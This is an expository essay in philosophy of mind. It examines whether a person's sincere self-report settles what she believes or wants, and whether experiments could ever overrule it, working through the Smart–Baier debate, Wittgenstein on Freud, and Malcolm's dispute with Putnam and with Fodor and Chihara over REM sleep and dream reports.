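# Self-report as the criterion for beliefs and desires, and whether experiments can check it

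## Beliefs, desires, and what it means to have a criterion for them

A self-report is what a person says when asked what she believes or wants. Pollsters, doctors and friends usually treat a sincere answer as settling the matter. Philosophers disagree about why a sincere answer carries this authority. Some regard it as very good evidence about a state of mind that exists whether or not she speaks, so better evidence could outweigh it. Others hold that its authority comes from what the words "believe" and "want" mean, so an experiment that contradicted it would be measuring something other than belief or desire.

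Ana, an imaginary driver, sincerely says that she believes the new bridge is safe and that she wants to move abroad. But she always drives the long way round instead of crossing it, and she never looks at job advertisements. Her friends may suspect that she has neither the belief nor the desire. Whether anything they found out could prove them right depends on what beliefs and desires are, and on how much authority her own report of them has.

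### What beliefs and desires are

In philosophy, to believe something is roughly to take it to be the case. Belief in this sense requires no reflection and implies no uncertainty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). For example, adults believe that they have heads, though they rarely think about it. Philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, a stance towards a proposition, which is whatever a sentence expresses. If one person hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life and another doubts it, they have different attitudes towards the same proposition. "Attitude" is the general word for a belief, a desire or any similar state that is about something. An attribution is a statement, by anyone, that someone has a certain attitude. If Ana's brother says "Ana believes that the bridge is safe" and Ana says "I believe that the bridge is safe", they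 make the same attribution. It is true if Ana believes the bridge is safe, even if the bridge is unsafe.

Philosophers disagree about what has to be true of Ana for her to believe that the bridge is safe. Representationalists hold that her mind must contain a stored representation with that content, which she can use in reasoning and planning. Dispositionalists look to what she does and would do, such as whether she would say yes if asked, show surprise at news of a crack, accept what follows from the bridge's being safe and rely on it in her plans. For interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett, she has the belief if attributing it to her reveals a pattern in her behaviour that an observer would otherwise miss. For example, a neighbour who boards up her windows and stocks up on supplies makes sense if we suppose that she expects a hurricane. Functionalists identify a belief by its typical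 causes, such as perception and inference, and its typical effects, such as action and assertion. These accounts overlap, and a philosopher can hold more than one of them. Most of them include readiness to say yes, but usually as one mark of belief among several. Anyone who wants a sincere answer to settle the matter by itself must therefore give that mark an authority that the others lack.

A belief alone never determines what a person does. Someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if she also thinks it will keep her dry and would rather not get wet. Ana's detour is therefore evidence against her believing that the bridge is safe only if we make certain assumptions about what else she thinks and wants. If she loved the river road, she would take it even if she were certain the bridge was safe. Some beliefs hardly show in behavior at all, such as that of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks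 Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet about it.

Desires, unlike beliefs, are neither true nor false. A belief is true if things are as the believer takes them to be, and a false belief is a mistake. A desire is satisfied if things come to be as the person wants, but she has made no mistake if they don't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* accordingly likens beliefs to assertions and desires to commands.

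Wanting something usually has many effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, feel the urge to do so if she has to wait, find the thought of tea pleasant and keep returning to it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects is essential, and their answers bear on whether Ana wants to move abroad. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Ana, who never looks at a job advertisement, seems to lack that disposition, unless a stronger desire or a practical obstacle stands in its way. On a pleasure-based theory, she wants to move if she is disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to her that she will go and displeasure when it seems that she won't, and she could meet that condition without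 doing anything to bring the move about. On a third family of theories, to want something is to believe that it is good, or for it to appear good.

### Assent, self-ascription and the case of desire

If a friend asks "Is the new bridge safe?" and Ana sincerely answers yes, she assents. Her answer is a statement about the bridge. If the friend asks "Do you believe that the bridge is safe?" and she answers "I believe that it is", she makes a self-ascription, a statement about herself. Both answers are self-reports when the friend uses them to learn what Ana thinks. Ludwig Wittgenstein, the Austrian philosopher whose later work shaped much of this debate, gives an example of a statement about the world used this way in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher examining a pupil already knows the answer and listens to find out about the pupil.

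In conversation, saying "I believe that p" serves nearly the same purpose as saying "p". Falvey (2000), in *The Basis of First-Person Authority*, considers someone who asks where the library is. A passer-by who answers "It's two blocks down" and one who answers "I believe it's two blocks down" both commit themselves to a location, the second more cautiously. A passer-by who answers "My friend believes it's two blocks down" doesn't commit herself to any location. But the second and third answers are both true if the person mentioned believes the library is two blocks down, wherever it actually is.

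This double character explains Moorean absurdity, an oddity named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. Suppose Ana said, "The bridge is safe, but I do not believe that it is." Both halves could be true, since a bridge can be safe while she doubts it, but nobody could do anything sensible with the remark. According to Falvey, such sentences are odd because the speaker expresses a commitment about the world in one half and takes it back in the other.

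Ana can answer the question about her belief by thinking about girders and inspections, without looking inward. Gareth Evans observed that a person who wonders whether she thinks there will be a third world war attends to the same facts as a person who wonders whether there will be one (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*, 2003). Nishi Shah and David Velleman raised an objection that complicates using Ana's answer as a measurement: considering the question may produce a new belief. If it does, her yes shows what she believes now but leaves open what she believed on last month's drives.

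Desire has no equally simple counterpart to assent. Even agreeing with the most obvious candidate, "Moving abroad would be a good thing," would not show that Ana wants to move abroad, because people can judge things good without wanting them and want things they judge bad. Someone may think it would be good to attend a school meeting and feel no inclination to go, and a smoker can want a cigarette that she considers bad for her in every way. Ana's agreement would establish her desire only if desiring something were the same as judging it good. Even some philosophers who tie desire to the good, among them Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie, distinguish a thing's appearing good from the belief that it is good. If desires resemble commands, they are neither true nor false, which would explain why Ana has no statement to assent to.

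To learn what a person desires, a questioner has to rely mostly on what that person says she wants, and this can be harder to report than a belief. Krista Lawlor describes Katherine, who is standing by her son's crib when the words "have another" start running through her head. The words don't tell her whether she longs for a second child or is only daydreaming. She imagines holding a newborn, notices that it makes her happy, and concludes that she does want one. For related reasons, critics of Evans's approach doubt that it works for desires as well as beliefs.

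### Sincerity, authority and error

A speaker is sincere if she says what she thinks is true and does not mean to deceive. She can still be wrong about most subjects, as a sincere witness can be wrong about the colour of a car. But when she speaks about her own attitudes, she has by default a standing that nobody else has, which philosophers call first-person authority. Falvey gives the example of a colleague who asked him about a student's dissertation. Falvey said he believed it was ready, and the colleague asked why he thought so. Both understood this as a request for reasons to think the dissertation was ready. Asking for evidence that Falvey really had the belief would have been baffling and probably rude.

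Authority in this sense is a feature of what people say and how hearers receive it. Barz (2018), in *Is There Anything to the Authority Thesis?*, distinguishes it from privileged access, the idea that each person's beliefs about her own mind are better founded than other people's beliefs about it. Privileged access might explain the authority, but so might the conventions of conversation.

Whether self-ascriptions have authority depends on how strong an authority is meant. Barz considers the claim that a hearer cannot rationally doubt a self-ascription if he assumes that the speaker is sincere, has made no slip of the tongue and is not confused about the concepts she uses. He rejects it for most attitudes, because people deceive themselves, sometimes in ways obvious to everyone who knows them well. The weaker claim that a hearer with no good reason for doubt may believe a self-ascription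 without further evidence survives his scrutiny. Barz adds that the same is true of much that people say about one another, so this claim does not set self-ascriptions apart. The difference between the two claims matters for Ana because her friends have something that looks like a reason for doubt, and only the weaker claim would let a good reason count against what she says about herself.

A person is infallible about a state of mind if she cannot be mistaken in thinking that she is in it. Few philosophers now believe that anyone is infallible about all her attitudes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kate's therapist wrongly tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate trusts the therapist, so she comes to believe this and would sincerely say so, although she still trusts her mother. A report is incorrigible if no accepted procedure can overrule it, but it can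 still be false. In a football league without video review or appeals, for example, the referee's decision on a goal is incorrigible even if he missed what happened on the line.

### Criterion and symptom

A criterion settles, as a matter of what a word means, whether the word applies. In the football case, Hertzberg explains in *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices*, the criterion of a goal is that the ball crosses the goal line while in play, because that is what "goal" means in football. Someone outside the stadium can tell from the crowd's roar that the home team has scored, but the roar is only a sign of a goal.

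Wittgenstein illustrated the contrast between a criterion and a symptom with a medical example in the Blue Book, notes he dictated to his students at Cambridge in 1933–34. He used "angina" in its older sense of a throat infection, and supposed that medicine defines it as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. A doctor who justifies the diagnosis by saying that he found the bacillus in the patient's blood gives the criterion. A doctor who says that the patient's throat is inflamed gives a symptom, a sign that experience has shown to accompany the condition the criterion defines. The claim that everyone with an inflamed throat has angina is a hypothesis, and one patient with an inflamed throat but no bacillus would refute it. No patient could refute the claim that everyone with an inflammation caused by this bacillus has angina, because it only repeats the definition.

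The line between criteria and symptoms can move. Wittgenstein remarked that doctors often use the name of a disease without having decided which phenomena are criteria and which are symptoms, and that it may be practical to define a word by something that used to be a symptom. In section 354 of *Philosophical Investigations* he calls this a fluctuation between criteria and symptoms, and warns that it creates the impression that there are only symptoms. His example of this mistake is the idea that experience teaches us that rain comes with sensations of wet and cold in just the way it teaches us that rain comes with a falling barometer. Those sensations can deceive us, but he thinks a definition makes the false appearance one of *rain* in particular. Hertzberg cautions that the Blue Book passage, with its tidy definitions, has shaped later debate more than Wittgenstein's ordinary use of the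 word "criterion" warrants, and many everyday words have no single defining test.

A change in definition can introduce a rival criterion, which is a second standard for settling the same question that can disagree with the first. Hertzberg mentions that some countries have replaced the stopping of the heart with the end of brain function as the legal criterion of death. A patient whose brain has stopped functioning while a ventilator keeps the heart beating is dead by the new standard but alive by the old one. A better symptom, by contrast, would only help doctors apply the standard they already had.

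Ana's case raises two questions. What would make it true that she believes the bridge is safe and wants to move abroad? And what, if anything, could show that it is false? The answer to the first limits the answers to the second. If her sincere word is the criterion, her detours are at most a symptom, and they can count against the attribution only by casting doubt on her sincerity. If her conduct is the criterion, her word is a symptom, and even a very reliable symptom can mislead. Wittgenstein writes that another person's belief shows itself in his behaviour and in his words, and he does not rank the two. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore, 2023) discusses an example from Eric Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist. Ben learns by email that a bridge has closed, complains about it to his wife and begins to plan another route, yet does not fully act on the news. On Schwitzgebel's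 account, Ben believes in some respects that the bridge is closed and in other respects does not, and it would be a mistake to insist on a yes or a no.

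## The argument that no experiment can overrule a sincere self-report

If Ana's sincere word is the criterion for what she believes and wants, her friends' evidence doesn't seem to count against it. The argument for this has four premises.

1. An attribution of a belief or desire is true or false only by some criterion.
2. When a speaker reports her own present belief or desire, the criterion is her sincere self-report.
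3. An experimenter either calibrates her measure against sincere self-reports or she does not. If she does, every disagreement between the measure and a sincere report counts as an error of the measure. If she does not, the measure is a rival criterion.
4. To adopt a rival criterion is to adopt a new concept.

Therefore no experiment shows a sincere self-report of a belief or desire to be false.

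Calibrating a measure means adjusting it until its readings agree with an already trusted standard, as a scale maker does with known weights.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Suppose an experiment did show that Ana's sincere report was false. If the experimenter had calibrated the measure against sincere reports, the disagreement would be an error in the measure and would show nothing about Ana. If the measure had not been calibrated that way, the result would involve a different concept, and Ana's report could still be true. Premises 1 and 2 explain why someone might accept premise 3. A disagreement counts against the measure because the sincere report already settles the matter, and an independent measure is a rival because sincere report is already the criterion.

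This reasoning depends on a strict reading of premise 2, on which a sincere report always settles the matter. This implies that a sincere report cannot be false, which is a stronger claim than saying that nobody can overrule it. On a looser reading, a speaker's word settles the matter unless somebody has a good reason to set it aside. Many people who take a friend's word about what she wants probably have something like this in mind. An experiment might supply such a reason, so the conclusion does not follow on this reading.

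### Testing Ana

Suppose a psychologist tests Ana's belief with a device that records sweating while people look at photographs of the bridge. The psychologist first tries it on 100 drivers who sincerely say the bridge is unsafe and 100 who sincerely say it is safe. The device registers alarm in 90 of the first group and 10 of the second. She counts those 10 as errors by the device, because her only reason to think it detects belief is that it usually agrees with what drivers say.

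Then Ana, who calls the bridge safe, sets off the device. By the psychologist's own method, this is an eleventh error. If the psychologist says that Ana is mistaken about herself and the other ten are not, she needs another reason to treat them differently. If she says that all eleven are mistaken, she gives up the standard by which the device was right about 180 of the 200 drivers. Premise 3 would fail if a measure of belief could justifiably be used to correct the reports it was calibrated against, as some instruments in other fields have been.

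Ana's desire to move abroad illustrates the other possibility. Suppose an economist counts people as wanting to emigrate only if they take steps to do so, and finds that Ana has taken none in five years. Ana can accept this finding and still say that she wants to go. The economist based his test on the action-based theory of desire, without asking anyone what they want. If premise 4 is true, he has measured something other than desire, perhaps effort to emigrate.

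A measure can also pass from one of these roles to the other. Rorty (1965), in *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories*, imagined children who learn words for sensations from portable encephalographs, devices that record the brain's electrical activity. The device murmurs "pain" in a child's ear whenever the appropriate process occurs in her brain. At first, the appropriate process is the one that accompanies sincere complaints by people who learned the word in the ordinary way. Later, it is whatever process the designers have always programmed the device to respond to. Rorty compares this with the metre, which came to be defined as whatever matches the Standard Meter. By the end, people in the story could tell a sincere speaker that she had not learned what pain is.

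### What experiments could still establish

Even if the conclusion is true, experiments can still be relevant to beliefs and desires. A device whose readings match sincere answers nine times in ten is a useful guide to what people think when nobody has asked them. Experiments can also investigate why people come to believe what they do. Premise 2 covers only present attitudes, so an experiment could still correct what a speaker says about her past ones.

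An investigator may also find that a report was insincere. In *Rorty's Critique of the Privacy Objection to the Identity Theory*, Fowler describes a girl who says that she has a headache and cannot go to school. Her mother can consider whether the girl wants to avoid something at school that day, whether she winces, whether she turns down her favourite food and whether her story survives questioning. Each check is fallible, but together they can show that she is probably telling the truth or probably lying.

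These independent checks matter to the argument. If Ana's friends called her insincere merely because she avoids the bridge, "sincere" would mean little more than "correct", and the conclusion would be trivial. Her friends need other evidence, for instance that she works for the company that built the bridge and has a reason to praise it.

### Smart and Baier on sensations

The best-known statements of these ideas come from a dispute about sensations. In *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), J. J. C. Smart defended the identity theory, the view that sensations are brain processes. He considered an objection about after-images, the patches of colour people sometimes see after looking at a bright light. The objector argues that someone who sincerely reports a yellowish-orange after-image, and has not chosen the wrong word, cannot be wrong. But people can be wrong about brain processes, since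 even a scientist looking into a brain might be having an illusion. The objector concludes that the experience and the brain process are different.

Smart replied that the objection shows only a difference between two ways of talking. He wrote that until the brain-process theory is much better and widely accepted, there will be no criteria for saying that Smith has a certain experience except Smith's own reports. People have therefore adopted a rule that "(normally) what Smith says goes". Smart accepted something like premise 2, but as a convention suited to what was known at the time. The word "normally" also allows exceptions, which the strict reading does not.

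Kurt Baier answered in 1962, in a passage that Rorty quotes. He granted that encephalograph readings might one day be absolutely reliable, but argued that this would only mean that they always matched truthful reports. If a reading contradicted Smith's report of a pain, others could infer that he was lying but not that he was mistaken, because "such a mistake is inconceivable". Baier concluded that physiology can provide evidence that someone is having an experience but can never set the criteria for it. His account of reliability anticipates the calibration half of premise 3, since if a device is reliable only in the sense that its readings match truthful reports, those readings cannot be used to correct a truthful report.

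In his reply, also from 1962, Smart conceded that when he felt a pain, no gadget attached to his skull could make him withdraw the statement that he was in pain. If the gadget found no suitable similarities among his brain processes across the occasions when he felt pain, he said, he would reject the identity theory and perhaps become a dualist, someone who believes that the mind is not physical. Rorty answered Baier that others could still overrule a sincere speaker if they had reason to doubt that he knew what "pain" means.

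Baier meant the fallibility of introspection to embarrass materialists, who hold that the mind is physical. Bogardus (2011) reports in *What certainty teaches* that many of them, including David Armstrong, accepted it, and that few philosophers now think introspection is infallible. Most still think it cannot be radically wrong, so that nobody could be in fierce pain while it seemed to her that she was not. The strict reading of premise 2 has therefore lost most of its support even for sensations, where it is most plausible.

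### Whether a new standard changes the subject

Premise 4 has a separate defence. Fowler imagines a community in which an encephalograph reading settles whether someone is in pain, provided the machine works and nobody misreads it. He thinks these people would not understand "pain" as we do. We are ready to say that a tooth hurts before any dentist has looked at it, without relying on anything we have seen or heard. Norman Malcolm made a similar charge against scientists who proposed physiological tests for dreaming.

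Wittgenstein had made a related point about Sigmund Freud in lectures at Cambridge between 1930 and 1933. According to the notes that G. E. Moore (1955) published, Wittgenstein credited Freud with discovering new phenomena and connections, but thought it misleading of him to talk as if he had found unconscious hatreds in the mind. Talking that way suggests that conscious and unconscious hatred differ as a seen chair differs from an unseen one. Wittgenstein instead compared the difference to that between calling a flower "blue" and calling it "artificial". A blue flower is a flower, but an artificial flower is something else that we call by the same name. If Ana's friends said that she unconsciously believes the bridge is unsafe, they might likewise be extending the word "belief" to a new kind of case.

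Ullin Place, another early defender of the identity theory, denied that a new way of checking a statement changes what the statement is about. In 1954 he debated the theory at Adelaide with Smart and C. B. Martin. Martin argued that sensations could not be brain processes because only the person who has a sensation can verify a statement about it, whereas several observers can check a statement about a brain process. Place replied, in a paper written for the debate and later printed in full in *Low Claim Assertions* (Place 1989), that statements of both kinds can be about the same event. For example, a sufferer's word establishes that something is a pain, and other people can check that a pin caused it, but both statements are about the same pain. Place later thought that the whole distinction owed too much to the doctrine that the way we verify a statement is part of what it means.

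Place's example shows that two statements can be about the same thing even if people check them in different ways, so a change of method alone doesn't prove a change of subject. But in his example the public information adds to the sufferer's report and never contradicts it. To refute premise 4, an opponent would need a case in which a new standard overturns some of the old verdicts while the subject stays the same. Whether the legal redefinition of death is such a case depends on whether lawmakers discovered something about death or decided to use the word differently.

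### From sensations to beliefs and desires

Neither Smart nor Baier gave an argument about beliefs. Rorty also restricted his discussion to sensations, because he believed thoughts would raise many separate problems. Speakers have first-person authority about their beliefs and desires as well as their pains, so in one respect the argument looks easy to extend. But Blackwood (2020), in *Expressivism, self-knowledge, and rational agency*, notes that this authority falls short of infallibility, and the strict reading of premise 2 requires more than fallible authority.

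Smart accepted the rule that what Smith says goes because nobody yet had any other criterion. That reason is harder to defend for beliefs and desires, because people already judge them by conduct, without brain science, as Ana's friends did when they began to doubt her. A defender of the argument must therefore show that conduct is only a symptom of belief and desire.

Baier reasoned that a mistake about one's own pain is inconceivable. As he pointed out, it makes no sense to say "I have a pain unless I am mistaken". But "I want to move abroad, unless I am mistaken" is unusual but intelligible, and someone like Katherine, unsure whether she longed for a second child, might well say something similar. Baier also held that other people can weigh evidence about whether someone is in pain but the person in pain cannot, whereas Katherine did weigh evidence about her own desire.

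People could conceivably be mistaken about their own beliefs too, as in the case of Kate and her therapist. Suppose Kate sincerely says "I believe that my mother is untrustworthy" but, when a friend asks whether her mother can be trusted, sincerely answers yes. Premise 2 makes both statements authoritative, but they conflict. A defender could say that assent outranks self-ascription, so Kate's answer to her friend settles what she believes. But then some sincere self-ascriptions would be false, and this would not help with desires, which have no simple counterpart to assent.

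Reports of attitudes also seem to have more implications than reports of sensations. Paul Feyerabend, whom Place quotes, suggested in 1963 that statements about our own minds seem certain because they have so little content. If someone says there is a table in front of her, we can predict that a glass will rest on it and that people will walk around it, and if a prediction fails, she may have to withdraw the statement. Feyerabend thought that statements about thoughts, sensations and feelings allow no such predictions. This is plausible for reports of after-images, but if Ana says she believes the bridge is safe, her friends expect her to use it when it is the quickest way home. If she doesn't, then given suitable assumptions about her other beliefs and desires, their prediction seems to have failed.

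### Reasons, causes and Freud

Wittgenstein's lectures suggest another ground for treating the speaker's report as final, one that suits attitudes better than sensations. In *Lectures on Philosophy*, a record of his 1932–33 classes, Wittgenstein (1979) called reasons and causes "two different orders of things". In an example from the same period, he imagined a traffic signal that acts on a driver like a drug. If the driver explains his stopping by this effect, he gives a cause. If he stops as though someone had told him that red means stop, he gives a reason. People find causes by experiment, whereas a reason depends on what the agent would accept as his reason.

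In lectures on Freud's theory of jokes, as Moore recorded them, Wittgenstein accused Freud of confusing reasons with causes, and he blamed this confusion for the "abominable mess" that Freud's disciples had made. He said that an analyst's explanation of a patient's laughter succeeds only if the patient agrees with it. Physics has nothing like this, because a physicist does not need the agreement of what he studies. Wittgenstein concluded that the patient was agreeing to a reason for his laughter and not to a hypothesis about its cause. He accepted that the patient had not thought of this reason when he laughed, and said that we learn nothing about what was happening at that moment by adding that the patient had thought of it "subconsciously".

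Franciotti (2017), in *Wittgenstein on Freud's Psychoanalysis*, gives an example of Freud's own reliance on the patient's agreement. At a party, a man means to ask the guests to toast his boss, but he says *aufzustossen* (to belch) instead of *anzustossen* (to toast). Suppose an analyst suggests he wanted to insult his boss. Freud held that such a patient will usually resist the interpretation, but that treatment cannot succeed until he accepts it.

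The contrast helps to explain why an experiment might not count against Ana's report. Suppose a psychologist shows that Ana takes the long way round because of a fright she had on another bridge as a child. The fright would be a cause of her detours, but this finding would not show that she thinks the new bridge is unsafe. If she denied that this thought was her reason, Wittgenstein's remarks would support her. But these remarks are about why people do things, and premise 2 is about whether they have certain beliefs and desires. Also, even if an analyst's explanation needs the agent's agreement, her agreement may not be enough to make it true.

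The separation of reasons from causes is disputed. Donald Davidson argued that explaining an action by a reason is one way of explaining it by a cause. If he was right, an experiment might show that the reason someone sincerely gives did not influence what she did. Jacques Bouveresse, whom Franciotti quotes, thinks Wittgenstein claimed only that explanation by reasons does not reduce to explanation by causes, not that the two are incompatible. On that reading, Wittgenstein's remarks do not rule out such an experiment. Bouveresse adds that Davidson saw no satisfying way to say what kind of cause a reason must be.

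A patient's agreement may also be the product of suggestion. Franciotti points out that Freud described treatment as a kind of "post-education", in which the analyst holds to his suppositions until the patient is convinced. Freud answered the worry that analysts merely impose their ideas by saying that clinical data would contradict such ideas. He also described a later phase of treatment in which patients correct the analyst's inferences themselves. Franciotti objects that patients reach that phase only after learning the premises of psychoanalysis. He uses this point to defend Wittgenstein against a charge of inconsistency for saying both that the explanation depends on the patient's agreement and that psychoanalysis imposes a mythology on the patient. Franciotti argues that both can be true if the mythology produces the agreement.

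This is a problem for premise 2, because induced agreement can be sincere. Analysts might tell half of a group of similar patients that they resent their fathers and the other half that they resent their mothers, and find that nearly everyone comes to agree. That result would be a good reason not to let the patients' agreement settle what they had felt before treatment. It would not show that any particular patient was wrong, since some may have resented the parent in question all along, and others may have begun to during treatment. A defender could restrict premise 2 to reports that nobody has induced, but she would then need a way to recognise them. Asking the speaker would not be enough, because a patient whose agreement came from suggestion may sincerely say that he reached it by himself.

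## Dream reports and sleep experiments: a test case

In the 1950s, sleep researchers treated dreams roughly as Ana's psychologist treated her belief. They found a bodily sign that usually agreed with what people sincerely said, then relied on it when people said nothing or contradicted it. Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher and friend of Wittgenstein's, objected that they were no longer studying dreams. He and his critics disagreed about premises 3 and 4 of the argument, which concern calibration and new concepts, and later experiments give some idea of who was right.

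Most people think of a dream as a series of experiences that someone has while asleep and may remember afterwards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming* calls this the received view. On this view, a dream report is excellent evidence of a dream, though the dreamer may have forgotten parts of it. Malcolm thought that the report instead settled whether someone had dreamt.

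### The Chicago experiments

Eugene Aserinsky, a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, noticed that sleepers' eyes sometimes dart behind closed lids. He guessed that they were following the images of a dream. In 1953 he and his supervisor, Nathaniel Kleitman, woke ten people during periods of eye movement and at other times. The sleepers reported dreams in 20 of the 27 awakenings with eye movements and recalled nothing in 19 of the other 23, according to Psychiatric News' *'53 REM Discovery Launched Study Of Sleep Disorders, Treatment*. Sleep with these eye movements is called rapid eye movement (REM) sleep. Brain activity during REM sleep resembles that of waking, but the muscles are unusually slack.

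William Dement, another of Kleitman's students, repeated the work on a larger scale. In their 1957 study, he and Kleitman woke nine people 351 times. The sleepers described a dream after 152 of the 191 awakenings in REM sleep (80 per cent) and after 11 of the 160 outside it (7 per cent). Montangero (2018), in *Dreaming and REM sleep, history and current conceptions*, describes two further tests from the same study. In one, the experimenters woke people either five or fifteen minutes into a REM period and asked whether the dream had lasted five minutes or fifteen. The answers tended to match the time elapsed. In the other, they compared the direction of the sleepers' eye movements with the dreams they described. One sleeper, woken after a minute of vertical movements, said that he had been climbing ladders and looking up and down.

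These tests compared the report with a record made before the sleeper spoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015) lists the question of whether dreams last for a time or enter memory all at once on waking. If they entered memory only on waking, one would not expect a dream to seem longer after a longer spell of REM sleep, although the longer spell could conceivably lead the waking brain to make up a longer story.

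Montangero also points out that the evidence was thin. Five of the nine people supplied nearly all the reports, there were few clear cases of vertical or horizontal movement, and only the laboratory that proposed the hypothesis had tested it. Dement and Kleitman also left out descriptions they thought too sketchy or incoherent to count as dreams. They still concluded that recordings of eye movements gave an objective method for studying dreams.

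### Malcolm's objection

Malcolm set out his view in a 1956 article and then, after the Chicago experiments, in a short book called *Dreaming* (1959). He asked how people acquire the concept of dreaming. If each person learned the word "dreaming" by noticing an inner state of her own, Malcolm argued, nobody could find out whether two people used it for the same state. Nor could anyone tell whether one person used it for the same state each time, since she would have only her own impression and no way of checking it. He concluded that the concept comes from the familiar practice of telling dreams.

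Dearden's thesis *Dreaming*, which shares its title with Malcolm's book, reconstructs the next step in Malcolm's argument. Malcolm held that if we use people's descriptions to determine what their inner states are, we cannot also ask whether the descriptions are mistaken. On his view, someone who asks whether he really dreamt, or whether it only seems so now that he is awake, must have a test other than the report in mind and is misusing the word "dream". Malcolm still distinguished the dream from the report, just as what a man says and does is the criterion for his having a sore foot but is not the sore foot itself. But he thought it made no sense to suppose that mankind might have told dreams without ever having any, or had dreams without ever telling one.

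This is premise 2 with dreams in place of beliefs and desires, and Malcolm also held a version of premise 3. Sutton explains in *Dreaming*, a survey of the philosophy and science of dreams, that Malcolm argued nobody could establish or maintain a physiological criterion for dreaming without going back to what people say when they wake. Dement and Kleitman had connected REM sleep with dreaming because people reported dreams when they woke from it.

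Malcolm could accept eye movements as a sign that someone would tell a dream if an experimenter woke him. He gave the same kind of account of a young man who murmurs his sweetheart's name in his sleep. Saying that the young man is dreaming about her means that he could tell a dream about her if he woke. If he wakes with nothing to tell, "You have forgotten it" means only "You have no dream to tell." Malcolm would say that a researcher who insisted that the young man must have dreamt, because his eyes had moved, was using the word "dream" for a new concept.

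Malcolm also denied that dreams have dates and durations under the ordinary concept. People who tell a dream over breakfast do not say at what minute of the night it took place, and he thought the question made no sense. In his view, researchers can adopt a convention of dating dreams by eye movements, but they do not thereby discover when a dream occurred. He could say the same about the man on the ladders, since researchers had observed only a relation between eye movements and a later report.

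### Putnam's reply

In his 1962 paper *Dreaming and "Depth Grammar"*, Hilary Putnam answered that science usually revises a concept without replacing it. His example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, was multiple sclerosis. The disease is hard to diagnose because its symptoms resemble those of other neurological diseases and most patients have only some of them. If neurologists found that a certain virus causes it, they would know something new about the disease and have a new way to test for it. By Malcolm's reasoning, they would now be talking about something other than multiple sclerosis. Putnam thought this was clearly wrong, and he saw no more reason to say it about researchers who find new ways of telling that someone is dreaming.

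A test for the virus could also overturn earlier diagnoses, whereas Place's example of the pin and the pain allowed no such correction. If doctors diagnosed a patient with multiple sclerosis years ago from textbook symptoms, and she turned out never to have had the virus, they would probably say that she had never had multiple sclerosis and that they had been treating her for the wrong disease. They would be unlikely to say that she had it in the old sense and lacks it in the new one. If so, premise 4 is false as a claim about all concepts, because here a new standard corrects an old one for the same disease.

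The example works because doctors took the symptoms to be effects of something they had not yet identified. It helps against Malcolm only if people who tell dreams also take themselves to be describing something further, which went on while they slept. They seem to, since they say they remember a dream clearly or have forgotten the middle of it. Malcolm granted that "remember" is the correct word, but thought we use it very differently for dreams. A man who claims to remember locking the door can go and look at the door. Nothing outside his telling can show that he misremembers a dream, and we cannot object that his story is impossible, because anything can happen in a dream.

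### Evidence without a criterion

In *Operationalism and ordinary language* (1965), Jerry Fodor and Charles Chihara attacked the reasoning that makes criteria seem unavoidable. They used drunkenness as an illustration. A high level of alcohol in the blood is a good sign that someone is drunk, and we know this because people have compared blood tests with cases of drunkenness, which they had to recognise in some other way. That other way may rest on a further correlation, but the series has to end somewhere. Wittgenstein and Malcolm concluded that it ends in a criterion, a sign that counts as evidence because of what the word means.

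Fodor and Chihara replied that one thing can be evidence of another through explanation, as well as through definition or observed correlation. When a physicist sees a track in a cloud chamber, a vessel of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails, she concludes that a particle has passed through. She has never compared tracks with particles she could see directly, and "particle" does not mean "thing that leaves tracks". She relies on a theory that explains the tracks, and much else, better than its rivals do. Fodor and Chihara suggested that people attribute pains, motives and dreams in a similar way. A child learns a system of connected ideas about the mind and uses it to explain what people say and do. On this account, a dream report is evidence of a dream because a dream would explain it. Eye movements and cries in the night can be evidence for the same reason, and no one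 kind of evidence automatically overrides the others.

They also drew out some odd consequences of Malcolm's view. Suppose Jones lies quite still all night and wakes with no impression of having dreamt. Most people would understand the statement that he has completely forgotten his dream, and would think it might be true. On Malcolm's view, nothing could make it true. Another of their characters sometimes has the strange feeling that he has just seen and heard his father ordering him home. One morning he wakes with this feeling, although he knows his father is dead. By Malcolm's criterion he must have dreamt it, and he would contradict himself if he said he had only had the feeling again.

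Malcolm's view also requires a second concept of dreaming, for nightmares. He admitted that if a man cries out, struggles and is hard to rouse, we call it a nightmare whether or not he can tell a dream afterwards. The philosopher David Pears, whose objections Dearden reports, noticed a difficulty even in the central cases, where the person does tell a dream. People sometimes correct themselves several times before they reach a version they accept, and Malcolm can only stipulate which version counts. Kate's two conflicting statements about her mother raised the same problem for beliefs.

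### What a defender of Malcolm can say

Dearden cautions that strange consequences do not refute Malcolm by themselves, because our ordinary ways of thinking about dreams might be confused. A defender can also keep parts of the view and give up others. Severin Schroeder (1997), in *The Concept of Dreaming*, separates three theses. He accepts the first, that the rules for using the word "dream" (its grammar) place dreams during sleep, and that nobody discovered this by observation. He rejects the second, that these rules prevent a dream from having a precise date. The third is that dreams do not consist of mental occurrences. Malcolm's main argument for it relies on the claim that such occurrences cannot be verified. Schroeder thinks this argument fails, but that other considerations show the thesis to be largely true.

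His first point is plausible. If a woman told us about fantastic events that she had seemed to witness while awake at her desk, we would call them a daydream or a hallucination, whatever a recording of her eyes had shown. But a rule of this kind still leaves facts that we need instruments to discover. The meaning of "sunset" guarantees that sunset comes at the end of the day, but we still need a clock to know the minute. A defender who follows Schroeder can therefore let researchers measure when dreams occur without accusing them of studying something other than dreams.

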